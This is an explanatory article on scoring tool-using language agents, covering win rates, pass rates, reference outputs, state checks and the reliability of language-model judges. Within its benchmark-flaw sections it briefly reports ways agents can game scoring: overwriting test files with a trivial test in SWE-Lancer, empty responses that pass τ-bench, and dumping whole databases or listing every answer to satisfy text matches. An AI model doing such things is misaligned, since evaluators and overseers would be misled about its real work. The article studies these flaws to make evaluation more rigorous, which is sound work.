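# Evaluating tool-using language agents by pairwise comparison instead of verified answers

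## What it means to score an agent without a known right answer

A tool-using language agent is a language model that carries out a request in steps, calling tools and reading their results. The tools are often application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or actions from another, such as a hotel search service, a sports database or a file store. Scoring an agent is easy when the right answer is known, but many of the requests people give to agents have no known right answer. Evaluators often handle these by showing a judge two attempts at the same task, one by the agent being tested and one for comparison. They count how often the judge, usually another language model, prefers the agent's attempt, and call that percentage the win rate. It is not obvious how the win rate relates to how often the agent succeeds.

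### One request and its trajectory

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel in downtown Houston tonight for under $180 and to say how the Rockets' last basketball game ended. Real test sets contain similar requests. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built a collection of 16,464 web APIs called ToolBench and had ChatGPT write instructions for them. One example in the prompt they gave it asks for basketball news and a hotel in downtown Houston.

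The full record of one attempt is a trajectory (ToolBench's term is "solution path"). In the format that Qin and colleagues use, each step holds a thought, the name of an API and the parameters for the call, and the API's response follows. For the Houston request it might run like this:

1. The agent reasons that it needs prices first, and calls a hotel API with the district, tonight's date and the $180 limit.
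2. The API returns eleven hotels.
3. The agent calls a sports API with the team's name and gets back a list of recent games.
4. The agent ends the attempt with a final answer: one hotel at $164, and a 112–104 win.

A verified outcome is a success or failure label from a check of the result itself, or from a person who inspected the whole attempt. Here a check would compare the score with the league's own record and query the hotel's price for the same night. A person reading the trajectory could catch subtler errors, such as the agent searching next Friday's prices by mistake and finding a $164 price that is real but useless. If the score is right but the hotel is wrong, the attempt fails because the user asked for both.

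### Why there may be no answer on file

The correct answer to the same request can change by the next day because the price has moved or the Rockets have played again, so Monday's answer key can mark a correct agent wrong on Tuesday. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *DynamicMCPBench*, using servers that support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. They re-ran 246 recorded trajectories against the live servers, and only 33% of the recorded effects came back identical. Almost all the other completed calls still worked but returned something different; changed formats or missing data explained just 0.4%. The rate of identical results depended heavily on subject, at 90% for developer tools but 19–25% for search-ranked scholarly and government sources.

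ToolBench's APIs failed more visibly. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that only 44.4% of calls to them still succeeded, and they could not reproduce the benchmark's published results months after its release. Silent changes in an API's responses are probably worse for an evaluator than failed calls, because a dead API leaves an error in the log while a new hotel price looks like any other response.

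One remedy is to recompute the answer every time. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) runs a second agent alongside the one under test, so that both answers are equally current. The second agent follows a plan that people have already validated. One of the hard tasks, a more complex version of the Houston request, asks the agent to work out a child's favourite basketball team from a clue, then list every Airbnb property within a 12-minute walk of the arena at $150–160 a night. This works, but revising the plans for 101 tasks took about 120 expert-hours. The method also needs a request with one definite answer, such as a list of every qualifying property, whereas "find me a hotel" has eleven possible answers.

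An agent can also find the Rockets' score by different routes. It could look up the game first, use a different sports API, or read the score in a news story. Qin and colleagues considered it "infeasible to annotate a fixed ground-truth solution path" for each instruction, because the APIs change and the possible paths have no limit. In the DynamicMCPBench corpus, 15.5% of the checkpoints that require a tool call accept two or more interchangeable tools, and some accept twelve. The true share could be higher, since Kamiński and colleagues did not measure how many equivalent tools their lists miss. In *LiveMCPBench* (2025), a judge receives a list of key points that any successful attempt must satisfy and decides whether the agent's attempt did, without matching tools. The variety of routes rules out only answer keys that specify a route, since the Rockets' score is the same whichever API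 supplied it.

Open-ended products, such as a spreadsheet comparing the eleven hotels or a briefing for the party's organiser, are harder to score because no single file is the correct one. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,320 such tasks for OpenAI from the work of 44 occupations. The products include slide decks, spreadsheets and design files, and a task takes a professional seven hours on average. Besides correctness, the expert graders often weighed structure, style and relevance, which can't be checked against a stored answer.

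Even a reference answer may be wrong. When annotators reviewed 750 DynamicMCPBench results, they judged 99% of the questions valid but found the reference answer fully correct only 79% of the time.

### From chatbots to tools

Chatbot evaluators were the first to face the problem of open-ended tasks. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected replies from six models, and asked both people and language models which replies were better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts on 85% of votes, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. AlpacaEval, from the same year, simplified the design by comparing every model with the same opponent. According to *NEFTune* (2023), GPT-4 compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of an older model, Text-Davinci-003. Qin and colleagues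 then modeled ToolEval on AlpacaEval, but used ChatGPT as the judge and compared trajectories instead of chat replies.

The early studies tested their judges against human preference. This is a sensible target for a travel blog post about Hawaii, one of the MT-Bench questions, but much less so for a question about a basketball score, because a reader can prefer an answer that gives the wrong score.

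### Two kinds of verdict, two kinds of rate

In single-output judging, the judge sees one attempt and gives it a score or a pass/fail verdict. The pass rate is the share of tasks that the judge passed. Each pass is a judgment, and it becomes a verified outcome only if someone checks the result or inspects the whole attempt.

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two attempts at one task and picks the better or declares a tie. With W wins and T ties for the agent over N comparisons, the usual formula, as given in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026), is

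win rate = (W + 0.5 × T) / N × 100%.

An agent with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses scores 50%. Swapping the two sides turns a win rate of 70% into 30%, and a model compared with itself scores 50%. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) treats both properties as essential to the measure.

Patwardhan and colleagues instead count each tie as a full win in the 47.6% they report for the model Claude Opus 4.1. By that count, the agent above would score 60% on the same 100 verdicts, so anyone comparing two published figures should first check how ties were counted.

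Pairwise comparison has practical advantages over a pass rate, even though a pass rate sounds closer to what people want to know. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe *Chatbot Arena*, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. They argue that thousands of strangers cannot share one grading scale, but each can say which of two replies is better. Zheng and colleagues add that a judge giving separate scores may miss small differences, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. However, the number of comparisons grows quickly, since ten agents make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Comparing every agent with one fixed reference output reduces this to one comparison per agent per task.

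### Three things called a "reference"

The word now causes trouble, because people use it for three different objects.

A reference output can come from another model. AlpacaEval first used Text-Davinci-003 for this, then replaced it with the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. *Self-Judge* (2024) lists results for the same version of GPT-4 against both opponents, with a win rate of 93.78% against the old one and 15.76% against the new one. AlpacaEval also changed its judge model, but the stronger opponent probably accounts for most of the 78-point drop.

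A reference output can also be the work of a human professional, as in GDPval. This may be a more stable standard, but people work in different ways. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) compared the model GLM 5.2 with two sets of experts on 220 GDPval tasks, one working without AI and one using it. The model matched or beat the experts using AI about half as often as it did the unaided ones. Zeinali and colleagues also do not assume that the experts' files are free of errors.

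A reference answer is an answer the evaluator believes to be correct and gives the judge as a guide. It is not one of the answers being compared. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases without a reference answer, and in 3 of 20 with one in the prompt. GPT-4 had written the reference answers itself, before seeing the competing answers, so they could also have been wrong. The Arena-Hard judge, one of those tested in *JudgeBench* (2024), also writes its own reference answer first. In LiveMCP-101, by contrast, the reference answer comes from executing the validated plan.

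One prompt can contain both a reference output and a reference answer. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra*, the "reference response" is one of the two competitors, and a separate slot holds an optional "reference answer" for context. For the Houston request, a reply from a rival model or a travel agent would be a reference output, while last night's score, copied from the league's site, would be a reference answer.

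### "Better" and "correct" are different claims

A win means that the judge preferred the agent's attempt to the reference output, not that the attempt succeeded. Suppose the agent recommends a $240 hotel that is over the user's budget and reports a game score from last season, while the reference output gives the same old score and no hotel. The judge may well prefer the agent's attempt, even though it got both parts wrong. A correct attempt can also lose if the reference output is correct too and the judge prefers it.

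Judges have biases of their own, but the gap would remain with a perfect judge. Imagine one that always prefers a success to a failure and declares a tie whenever both attempts succeed or both fail. Let p be the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds and q the same share for the reference output. Write a for the share where only the agent succeeds and r for the share where only the reference does. The judge declares a tie on everything else, so the win rate is a + (1 − a − r)/2, which is 1/2 + (a − r)/2. Tasks on which both succeed count equally in p and q, so a − r equals p − q, and

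win rate = 50% + (p − q)/2.

The win rate therefore determines only the difference between the two success rates. A 50% win rate is possible whether both succeed 95% of the time or both succeed 5% of the time. A 70% win rate puts the agent 40 points ahead, but its own success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Calculating the agent's success rate, p, requires knowing the reference's rate, q, which requires verified outcomes for the reference output. Real judges make the problem worse because they pick a winner in many cases that this judge would call a tie.

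Guo and colleagues' reruns of ToolBench fall near the low end of that range. They ran GPT-3.5 three times on the same 200 instructions and compared the second and third runs with the first. Those runs had win rates of 46.5% and 53%, about what one would expect when a model is compared with itself. The evaluator judged that the second run solved only 16 of the 200 tasks and the third only 20. These counts are somewhat uncertain, because the evaluator was also a GPT-3.5 model, which Guo and colleagues consider too weak for the job. But even a much better agent would have scored about 50% against itself.

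Losing to a strong reference can make an output look worse than it is. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human professional's and asked other experts how bad they were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, and in 23% the new grader preferred the model's version.

Zeinali and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with an expert's file "does not establish absolute task quality", but they still count a win or a tie as a success when they assign dollar values to the model's work. That is defensible if the expert's file would have satisfied a client, but the win rate cannot show whether it would have. Chatbot Arena partly addresses the lack of an absolute measure by giving voters a "both are bad" button as well as one for a tie. A judge limited to win, loss or tie cannot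 record that both attempts failed, for example that neither found the user a hotel.

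## Deciding which parts of a task can be checked directly

A short program can check the price and the score in the Houston request, so those parts don't need a judge. Running the program on both the agent's output and the reference output gives the success rate of each on those parts. Programs usually check an agent's tool calls, the final state of a database or file system, the text of the answer, or the results of tests, and each kind of check works only for some tasks.

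### Tool calls

The simplest check compares the agent's tool calls with a list of expected ones. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) works partly this way. BFCL parses each call into a syntax tree so that a program can compare function names and arguments regardless of spacing. This check suits requests that one call can answer, such as tonight's weather in Houston, but fails when different calls can produce the same result, as with the Rockets' score.

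Rules about the calls allow more variation than a fixed list does. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) writes such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before or after what. In one example, an agent answering a question about a code repository must search before answering, open a file, and cite only what appeared in a tool result. Two runs give the same answer, but the agent searched in one and answered from memory in the other, so only the first run satisfies the rules. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight.

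Rules like these would catch an agent that invented a basketball score, but not the agent that searched next Friday's hotel prices by mistake, because its $164 price did appear in a tool result.

### The final state

Another approach ignores the route and looks at what the agent changed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, put an agent in the role of a customer service representative for an airline or a shop, with a language model playing the customer. In one task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The scoring works as follows:

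1. Before the test, a person writes down the database changes that a correct agent would make. Here there is only one, the return of the water bottle with a refund to her credit card.
2. After the conversation, a program compares the agent's final database with the one those changes produce. The two must be identical.
3. The program also checks that the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts.
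4. Each comparison gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product.

The agent can look things up in any order and word its messages in any way, but the evaluator needs a database that can be reset and a task with exactly one right outcome. To find ambiguous tasks, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those with few or no successes. They also warn that an agent may pass without succeeding. An agent that returns an item without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy, but the database ends up the same as if it had asked.

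Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 have known problems in their grading or specification, according to Princeton's benchmark page *τ-bench (airline, original)*. The companion page for a cleaned-up subset, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists answer keys with wrong passenger details and keys that require canceling flights the policy forbids agents to cancel.

Other tasks have no single right outcome because the rules are unclear. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examined the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but lets the customer upgrade the cabin, and it doesn't say whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Seven of the 50 tasks depended on gaps like this one. Excluding them raises GPT-5's success rate from 60.0% to 64.5%. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark,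 has since released *τ³-Bench*, which corrects wrong expected actions and ambiguities. Cao notes that the corrections did not change the policy, and that two tasks now have opposite answers to the upgrade question.

State comparison is weakest when the right outcome is no change. Some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, and a correct agent refuses, leaving the database unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that only returns empty responses therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The successor, τ²-bench, has the same weakness. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried an empty attempt on 146 of its airline and banking tasks, and it got full marks on 23. A do-nothing agent is easy to run, and its score should be reported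 beside any pass rate that depends on state comparison.

### Text and tests

Checking an answer for required text works well for totals, scores and order numbers, which people write in only a few ways. Even then, a search for "112–104" fails an agent that writes "112 to 104" and passes one that writes "the Rockets did not win 112–104". An agent can also pass by listing every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues calculated that an agent could pass 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks by printing the whole database. Text matching also can't establish that a briefing is useful or that an explanation makes sense.

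When the product is a program, the evaluator can run it. This requires an environment that can be rebuilt for every attempt and inputs that expose mistakes. KernelBench, a benchmark of code written by agents for graphics processors, tested each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the arrays. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues checked the tests in DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, by removing one block of changes at a time from the known correct solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks.

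Some tests contradict the instructions. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, asked for PostgreSQL code, but its tests were written for Spark SQL, a different dialect. The maintainers fixed the mismatch in a release described by Terminal-Bench (2026). *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) counts mismatches between instructions and tests in 16 of the 28 tasks revised for that release. The maintainers loosened the test more often than they rewrote the instruction, because stating what the test checks gives the agent part of the solution.

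Agents may also be able to alter the tests used to score them. In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files with a trivial test and score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

### How often the official labels are wrong

These examples come mostly from people looking for flaws, so they don't show how often a check misjudges an ordinary attempt. Vaghasiya and colleagues measured this in July 2026 on 496 tasks from four benchmarks. Three expert annotators read the full trajectories, including tool results and state changes, decided whether the agent had done what the user asked, and resolved disagreements through adjudication. The work took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task. If all three read every trajectory, each spent an average of less than four minutes on it, which is little time for a long trajectory.

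The official label disagreed with the experts on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | Main method of scoring | Tasks | Labels the experts rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Final database, plus statements about the conversation | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge compares the answer with reference claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Tool calls and the state of a simulator | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
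| LiveMCPBench | Judge reads the trajectory and answer | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

Pooling the rows gives an error rate of 16% for the two benchmarks that rely mainly on direct checks and 22% for the two that rely on judges. This difference is weak evidence for direct checks, because the tasks differ and Vaghasiya and colleagues audited each benchmark with only one agent, Kimi-K2.6 for τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 for the other three. A different agent could trigger more errors or fewer. The τ²-bench score also depends partly on a judge. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that 40 retail tasks in the March 2026 release include statements about the conversation that a language model judges.

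Many of the BFCL errors occurred because the program compared whole objects when only a few fields mattered to the user, so a difference in punctuation could fail an attempt. The program also stopped some attempts before the agent could correct itself.

In one τ²-bench case, the customer asked the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The database was right and all five expected calls matched, but the attempt failed because the answer did not contain "1628". That figure included the reservations the customer was cancelling. (Vaghasiya and colleagues file the case under Retail, although it plainly concerns flights.)

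In another case, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without returning either. The attempt passed because the expected database was also unchanged. Either the answer key was wrong or its author thought the agent should not make the returns, and comparing the databases can't show which.

Eight of the 11 τ²-bench errors were correct attempts marked as failures, and AgentRewardBench also found that rule-based scoring undercounts web agents' successes. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that official checks were more often too lenient. These findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues deliberately constructed flawed attempts to see which would pass, while the audit used the attempts one agent happened to make. Someone choosing a check should expect both kinds of error.

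Vaghasiya and colleagues also audited repeatability by running LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and settings. The mean score was 69.4%, and scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 of the 95 tasks. In each run, the agent attempted every task again, then a language model wrote new key points for the task and a judge applied them. The spread therefore combines variation in the agent with variation in the judging, and only repeated scoring of the same saved trajectories could separate them.

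The standard deviation across the 23 runs was 5.4 points. If every task had an independent 69.4% chance of passing in each run, it would be about 4.7, and tasks that always pass or always fail would lower it further. So either few tasks got a consistent result, or something shifted many results at once, or these runs happened to vary more than usual. In each case, a single run can't support a claim that one agent beats another by five points.

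### Putting the state checks first

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a benchmark called Tool-Veritas (unrelated to Veritas), which evaluates each attempt first with a program and then with a judge. The program checks facts about the state, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains an event, and the attempt must pass every required check. The judge assesses only what these checks cannot express, such as whether the agent's confirmation to the user was adequate. The judge cannot overturn a failed check, so an agent that fluently reports a booking gets no credit if the booking does not exist.

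Six models each attempted 70 tasks, and Tool-Veritas agreed with expert judgments on 401 of the 420 attempts, or 95.5%. In all 19 disagreements, Tool-Veritas marked as failed an attempt that the experts passed. Agreement with experts was only 69% to 90% for the four audited benchmarks, but Vaghasiya and colleagues caution that this is not a controlled comparison because the tasks and models differ.

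The 95.5% agreement is also less impressive than it looks. The experts passed 365 of the attempts, so a program that passed everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. The experts passed about a quarter of the attempts that Tool-Veritas failed. The judge rejected only two of the 348 attempts that satisfied the state checks. The result supports careful state checks but provides almost no evidence of how well the judge does its part.

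*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives better evidence for the order because its methods scored the same attempts. Im ran 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench. Two annotators, one of them Im, labeled 120 of these without seeing any automatic verdict. With the sample weighted to represent the full set, τ²-bench's own scoring matched their labels for task success 81.8% of the time. A judge using the small model GPT-4.1 mini matched them 58.4% of the time, and nearly all its errors were failed attempts that it marked as passing. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched them 73.7% of the time.

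The sample included 11 conversations in which the agent made a forbidden change to the database, and the small judge passed all of them. A crude program caught all 11 by checking only whether the task called for a change and whether one occurred. It matched the annotators 76.6% of the time. Because it does not check what the change was, it missed 25 cases in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

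### Splitting one task

Suppose the Houston user now asks the agent to book a downtown hotel under $180 for tonight and send the group a note with the hotel and the score of the Rockets' last game. The evaluator has a test copy of the booking and messaging systems.

An evaluator can start by listing what must be true for the task to succeed, with each requirement written so that it can fail independently of the others. The list should include requirements the user didn't mention, such as booking only one room and getting the user's agreement before paying. Changes to outside systems deserve the most attention. In an analysis of τ-bench trajectories, *SABER* (2025) found that deviations in state-changing calls were the decisive predictors of failure.

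Zhang and colleagues judge each requirement by the final state wherever possible, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. They use the trajectory only for requirements that can't be judged that way. If no available evidence bears on a requirement, they declare it unchecked rather than invent a test for it.

**Write the loosest check that still separates right from wrong.** A check for the $164 hotel would fail an agent that booked an equally suitable one at $172. The conditions themselves make a better check:

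| Requirement | Evidence | Check | An attempt that must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room for tonight | Booking database | Exactly one new booking, with tonight's date, and no other changes | A room for next Friday |
| Downtown and under $180 | Booking record and hotel list | District matches and the full price is below $180 | A room that costs $184 with tax |
| Agreement before payment | Trajectory | The user replies to the proposal before the booking call | Booking first and asking afterwards |
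| Correct score | Sent note and league record | Both teams have the right number of points, in any format | A score from last season |
| A clear, suitable note | Sent note | None, so this goes to the judge | |

A program can check only part of the third row. It can confirm that the user replied before the booking, but a judge may have to decide whether "I guess that works" counts as agreement.

**The checks can be tested on attempts with known outcomes.** A correct attempt must pass, and so must harmless variations, such as a different suitable hotel or one extra search. An empty attempt must fail, and so must near-misses like those in the last column, each of which gets one thing wrong. Zhang and colleagues built near-misses mechanically for τ²-bench by dropping a step from the correct solution or shifting one value slightly. On 33 of the 146 tasks, the official check rejected the empty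 attempt but accepted at least one near-miss. It caught only about half of the near-misses for those tasks on average.

An evaluator should read some real attempts, because constructed examples cover only the mistakes the evaluator thought of. The sample should include passes, since an audit of failures alone cannot find an attempt that got full marks without returning an order it should have returned. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has this limit, because all 150 trajectories it examines had been scored as failures. Failures are still useful for finding broken tasks. *SENTINEL* (2026) replayed 2,572 failed attempts at banking tasks and found some tasks that no correct agent could pass.

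**The judge should assess what cannot be checked directly.** For this request, that is the wording of the note and any doubtful agreement, perhaps using a rubric (a list of criteria). In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator should first run the same checks on the reference output. If only one attempt passes, it wins without a judge. If both pass, the judge compares their notes. If both fail, the evaluator records a double failure.

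## Running the original procedure: how ToolEval compares two solution paths

ToolEval, the evaluator that Qin and colleagues built for ToolBench, follows almost the same order. An attempt that passes beats one that fails, and a judge decides the remaining pairs. However, the judge, ChatGPT, also decides which attempts pass by reading each trajectory. No program checks the hotel's price or the Rockets' score. If both attempts pass or both fail, ChatGPT compares their trajectories to find a winner.

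### What counts as a pass

An agent in ToolBench ends its attempt by calling one of two functions, "Finish with Final Answer" or "Finish by Giving Up". The judge has to decide whether the request was solvable before it can label the attempt. A request is solvable if at least one of the available tools might help. It is unsolvable if every tool is irrelevant or if the request contains invalid information, such as a bad email address. The label then depends on what the agent did:

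| Request | What the agent did | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Answered the whole request | Pass |
| Solvable | Got useful results but gave an incomplete answer, refused or gave up | Fail |
| Solvable | Gave up after trying only a few APIs | Fail |
| Solvable | Tried every API, got nothing useful, and gave up or left the request unresolved | Pass |
| Solvable | Gave an answer that the judge can't assess | Unsure |
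| Unsolvable | Gave up or refused | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Found a way to answer after all | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Made up a result | Fail |

Some agents that give up should pass, because when an API no longer works, an agent that admits it found nothing has done better than one that invents an answer. But the pass rate then counts both requests that the agent fulfilled and requests that it had an acceptable reason for not fulfilling.

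The rules can also produce strange results. Suppose one agent finds the Houston user a $164 hotel, but its sports API returns an error, and it says it couldn't get the score. Under the rules as written, it fails because it got useful results but answered only half of the request. A second agent formats the date wrongly in every call, gets only errors from every API, and gives up. The same rules give it a pass, so it beats the agent that found a hotel.

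Unsolvable requests raise the pass rate further. Under Qin and colleagues' rules, an agent fails if it invents a result for an unsolvable request. But according to Guo and colleagues, the procedure in use passes every attempt at a request labeled unsolvable. The procedure also chooses pass or fail at random in some cases where the judge is unsure. *AnyTool* (2024), which proposes a different protocol for the same benchmark, objects that counting unsolvable requests as solved gives an "artificially high pass rate".

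Guo and colleagues reran GPT-3.5 on 200 ToolBench instructions using two methods, and their results show the size of the effect. With ReACT, the agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls along a single path. With DFSDT, a search method that Qin and colleagues introduced, it can abandon a path, return to an earlier step and try something else. In the first run of each, the pass rate was 33.0% with ReACT and 50.5% with DFSDT, but the judge labeled 19 answers as solved with ReACT and 17 with DFSDT. The number of tasks it called unsolvable rose from 23 to 68, even though the tasks were the same.

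### How the winner is chosen

Given one request and two trajectories, ToolEval works as follows:

1. The judge labels each trajectory at least four times, and the majority label stands.
2. If one trajectory passed and the other failed, the one that passed wins. The judge does not compare them.
3. If both passed or both failed, the judge compares them under six criteria and returns a win, a loss or a tie. It does this at least four times too, and the majority verdict stands.
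4. A tie counts as half a win in the win rate.

The instructions published with the code in OpenBMB's *ToolBench* (2023) use seven votes for both kinds of verdict. They also require pass results for both agents before the comparison can start, since step 2 depends on them. Taking several votes makes a verdict more repeatable, but it doesn't help if the judge misreads a trajectory the same way each time.

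The six criteria for step 3 are:

| Criterion | Which trajectory is better |
|---|---|
| Information richness | The one whose final answer has significantly more of the necessary information; two sufficient answers tie |
| Factuality | The one that describes more accurately what it did and what failed |
| Reasoning | The one that explains in more detail why the request remains unresolved, if it does |
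| Milestones | The one that reached more milestones along the way |
| Exploration | The one that tried more potentially useful APIs |
| Cost | The one with fewer repeated calls, if both used the same number of APIs |

"Factuality" here means only whether the agent reports its own work honestly, not whether the Rockets won 112–104. If the sports API returns a game from last season and the agent faithfully repeats the score, this criterion does not penalize it.

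The exploration criterion is harder to defend. If one agent gets the Rockets' score from the first API it tries and another consults three more sports APIs, the second gets credit for exploration, although the user waits longer for the same score. The cost criterion doesn't correct this, because it applies only when both agents used the same number of APIs. Extra calls can be valuable when sources disagree, but the exploration criterion rewards trying more APIs whether or not they improve the answer. It may also favor DFSDT, which searches more by design.

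### The published scores

Qin and colleagues compared every agent with ChatGPT using ReACT. There were 1,100 test instructions in six groups, ranging from requests for a single tool to requests that combine tools from different categories. They gave most agents the APIs that each instruction was written for, so finding the right tools was not part of the test. ChatGPT with ReACT passed 40.2% of the tasks. Some of the other averages were:

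| Agent | Pass rate | Win rate against ChatGPT with ReACT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, DFSDT | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| ToolLLaMA, DFSDT | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| ChatGPT, DFSDT | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4, ReACT | 57.2% | 64.4% |
| Text-Davinci-003, DFSDT | 43.1% | 46.3% |
| ToolLLaMA, ReACT | 29.0% | 47.0% |
| Claude-2, ReACT | 6.8% | 34.4% |

ToolLLaMA is the model that Qin and colleagues trained on ToolBench. Pass rate and win rate mostly rise together. However, Text-Davinci-003 passed slightly more tasks than the reference but lost more comparisons than it won. ToolLLaMA with ReACT passed far fewer tasks than Text-Davinci-003 with DFSDT but had a slightly higher win rate.

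In the group of 100 instructions that combine tools from different categories, Claude-2 with DFSDT won 65% of its comparisons but passed only 28% of the tasks. The reference agent passed 22%, so on most of these tasks the judge was comparing two failed attempts.

Vicuna and Alpaca, two chatbots not trained to use tools, scored zero on both measures. The reference failed about 60% of the tasks, so most of these comparisons were also between two failures. If the judge actually compared them, it chose the reference's failure every time.

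### Two checks of the judge

Qin and colleagues tested the judge against people on 300 instructions. People labeled three agents' solutions as passes or failures and picked winners between ChatGPT with DFSDT and ChatGPT with ReACT. The judge agreed with them on 87.1% of the pass-or-fail labels and 80.3% of the winners. Qin and colleagues concluded that it was "a credible evaluator", but the project's leaderboard page, OpenBMB's *ToolEval Leaderboard*, warns that automatic evaluators can be wrong.

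They also found, to their surprise, that human experts often disagreed about which trajectory was better. One expert may prefer an agent that reaches the answer quickly with a few APIs, while another may prefer one that tries all the APIs to cross-check the information. The exploration criterion favors the second agent. Qin and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with each other, so it is hard to know how good the judge's 80.3% agreement is. The judge is about as reliable as another expert if two experts agree only 80% of the time, but much worse if they agree 95% of the time.

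Guo and colleagues got a much less favorable result when they built StableToolBench. They had three people establish the correct verdicts for questions sampled from their own experiments: 100 about whether a task was solvable, 50 about whether an answer solved it, and 50 comparisons.

| Judge | Solvable or not | Solved or not | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 68% | 56% |
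| GPT-4 Turbo | 80% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini Pro | 82% | | |
| Claude 2 | 71% | | |

If the choice is between a win and a loss, 56% is barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The same family of model agreed with people 80.3% of the time in the first check.

With only 50 comparisons, the 56% is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 69%. That still excludes 80.3%, so the size of the sample alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Neither paper gives a cause, but the two checks differ in several ways that could matter:

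- **The pairs.** Qin and colleagues compared one model with itself under two search methods. Guo and colleagues sampled from experiments with several models. It isn't obvious which should be harder to judge.
- **The easy cases.** ToolEval settles a pair automatically when only one attempt passes. If the 300 instructions included such pairs, agreement partly measures the pass labels, where the judge did better. A sample containing only pairs with the same outcome would be harder.
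- **The labels.** The first figure is agreement with annotators in a task where experts often disagreed. The second is accuracy against labels that three people settled. Different instructions to the annotators, or a different treatment of ties, could move either figure.
- **The tools.** By the time of the second check, more than half of ToolBench's API calls no longer worked. Trajectories full of errors may be harder to rank than those with useful results.

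The two results therefore don't show that the judge got worse. An evaluator using a similar judge today should not assume either figure applies, because accuracy evidently depends on which pairs the judge compares and how people label them.

Errors in the pass labels also affect the win rate. In the second check, GPT-4 Turbo judged 74% of the answers correctly. If its errors on the two attempts in a pair were independent, it would label both correctly only about 55% of the time. When it wrongly passes one attempt and fails the other, the passed attempt wins under the rule, and no later comparison can correct the result.

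### How StableToolBench repaired the procedure

Guo and colleagues changed three parts of the benchmark: the tools, the tasks and the judge.

Guo and colleagues built a server for tool calls that first looks for a stored response to the same call. If there is none, it tries the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response from the API's documentation and up to five examples of real calls. The server had about 165,000 stored responses, and between 76% and 97% of the calls in their main tests matched one. When they disabled half of the working tools, the average pass rate of GPT-3.5 with ReACT fell only from 49.1% to 49.0%.

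The drawback of this stability is that some tool results are made up. Guo and colleagues explain that a simulated weather API needs to return a reasonable temperature, not the real one. A simulated sports API could likewise invent a plausible Rockets score. That is acceptable for testing whether an agent can use tools, but a pass means that the agent handled the simulated world well, and its answer can't be checked against the league's records.

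Guo and colleagues decided once, before any agent ran, which requests were solvable. They had GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 vote on the 1,100 tasks and kept 765. An agent therefore can't gain passes just because the judge calls more of its tasks unsolvable. However, the three models were right only 71% to 82% of the time on the sampled questions, so the remaining set probably contains some unsolvable requests and excludes some solvable ones. The filter also changed the mix of tasks, keeping 163 of the 200 in one single-tool group but only 106 of the 200 in one multi-tool group.

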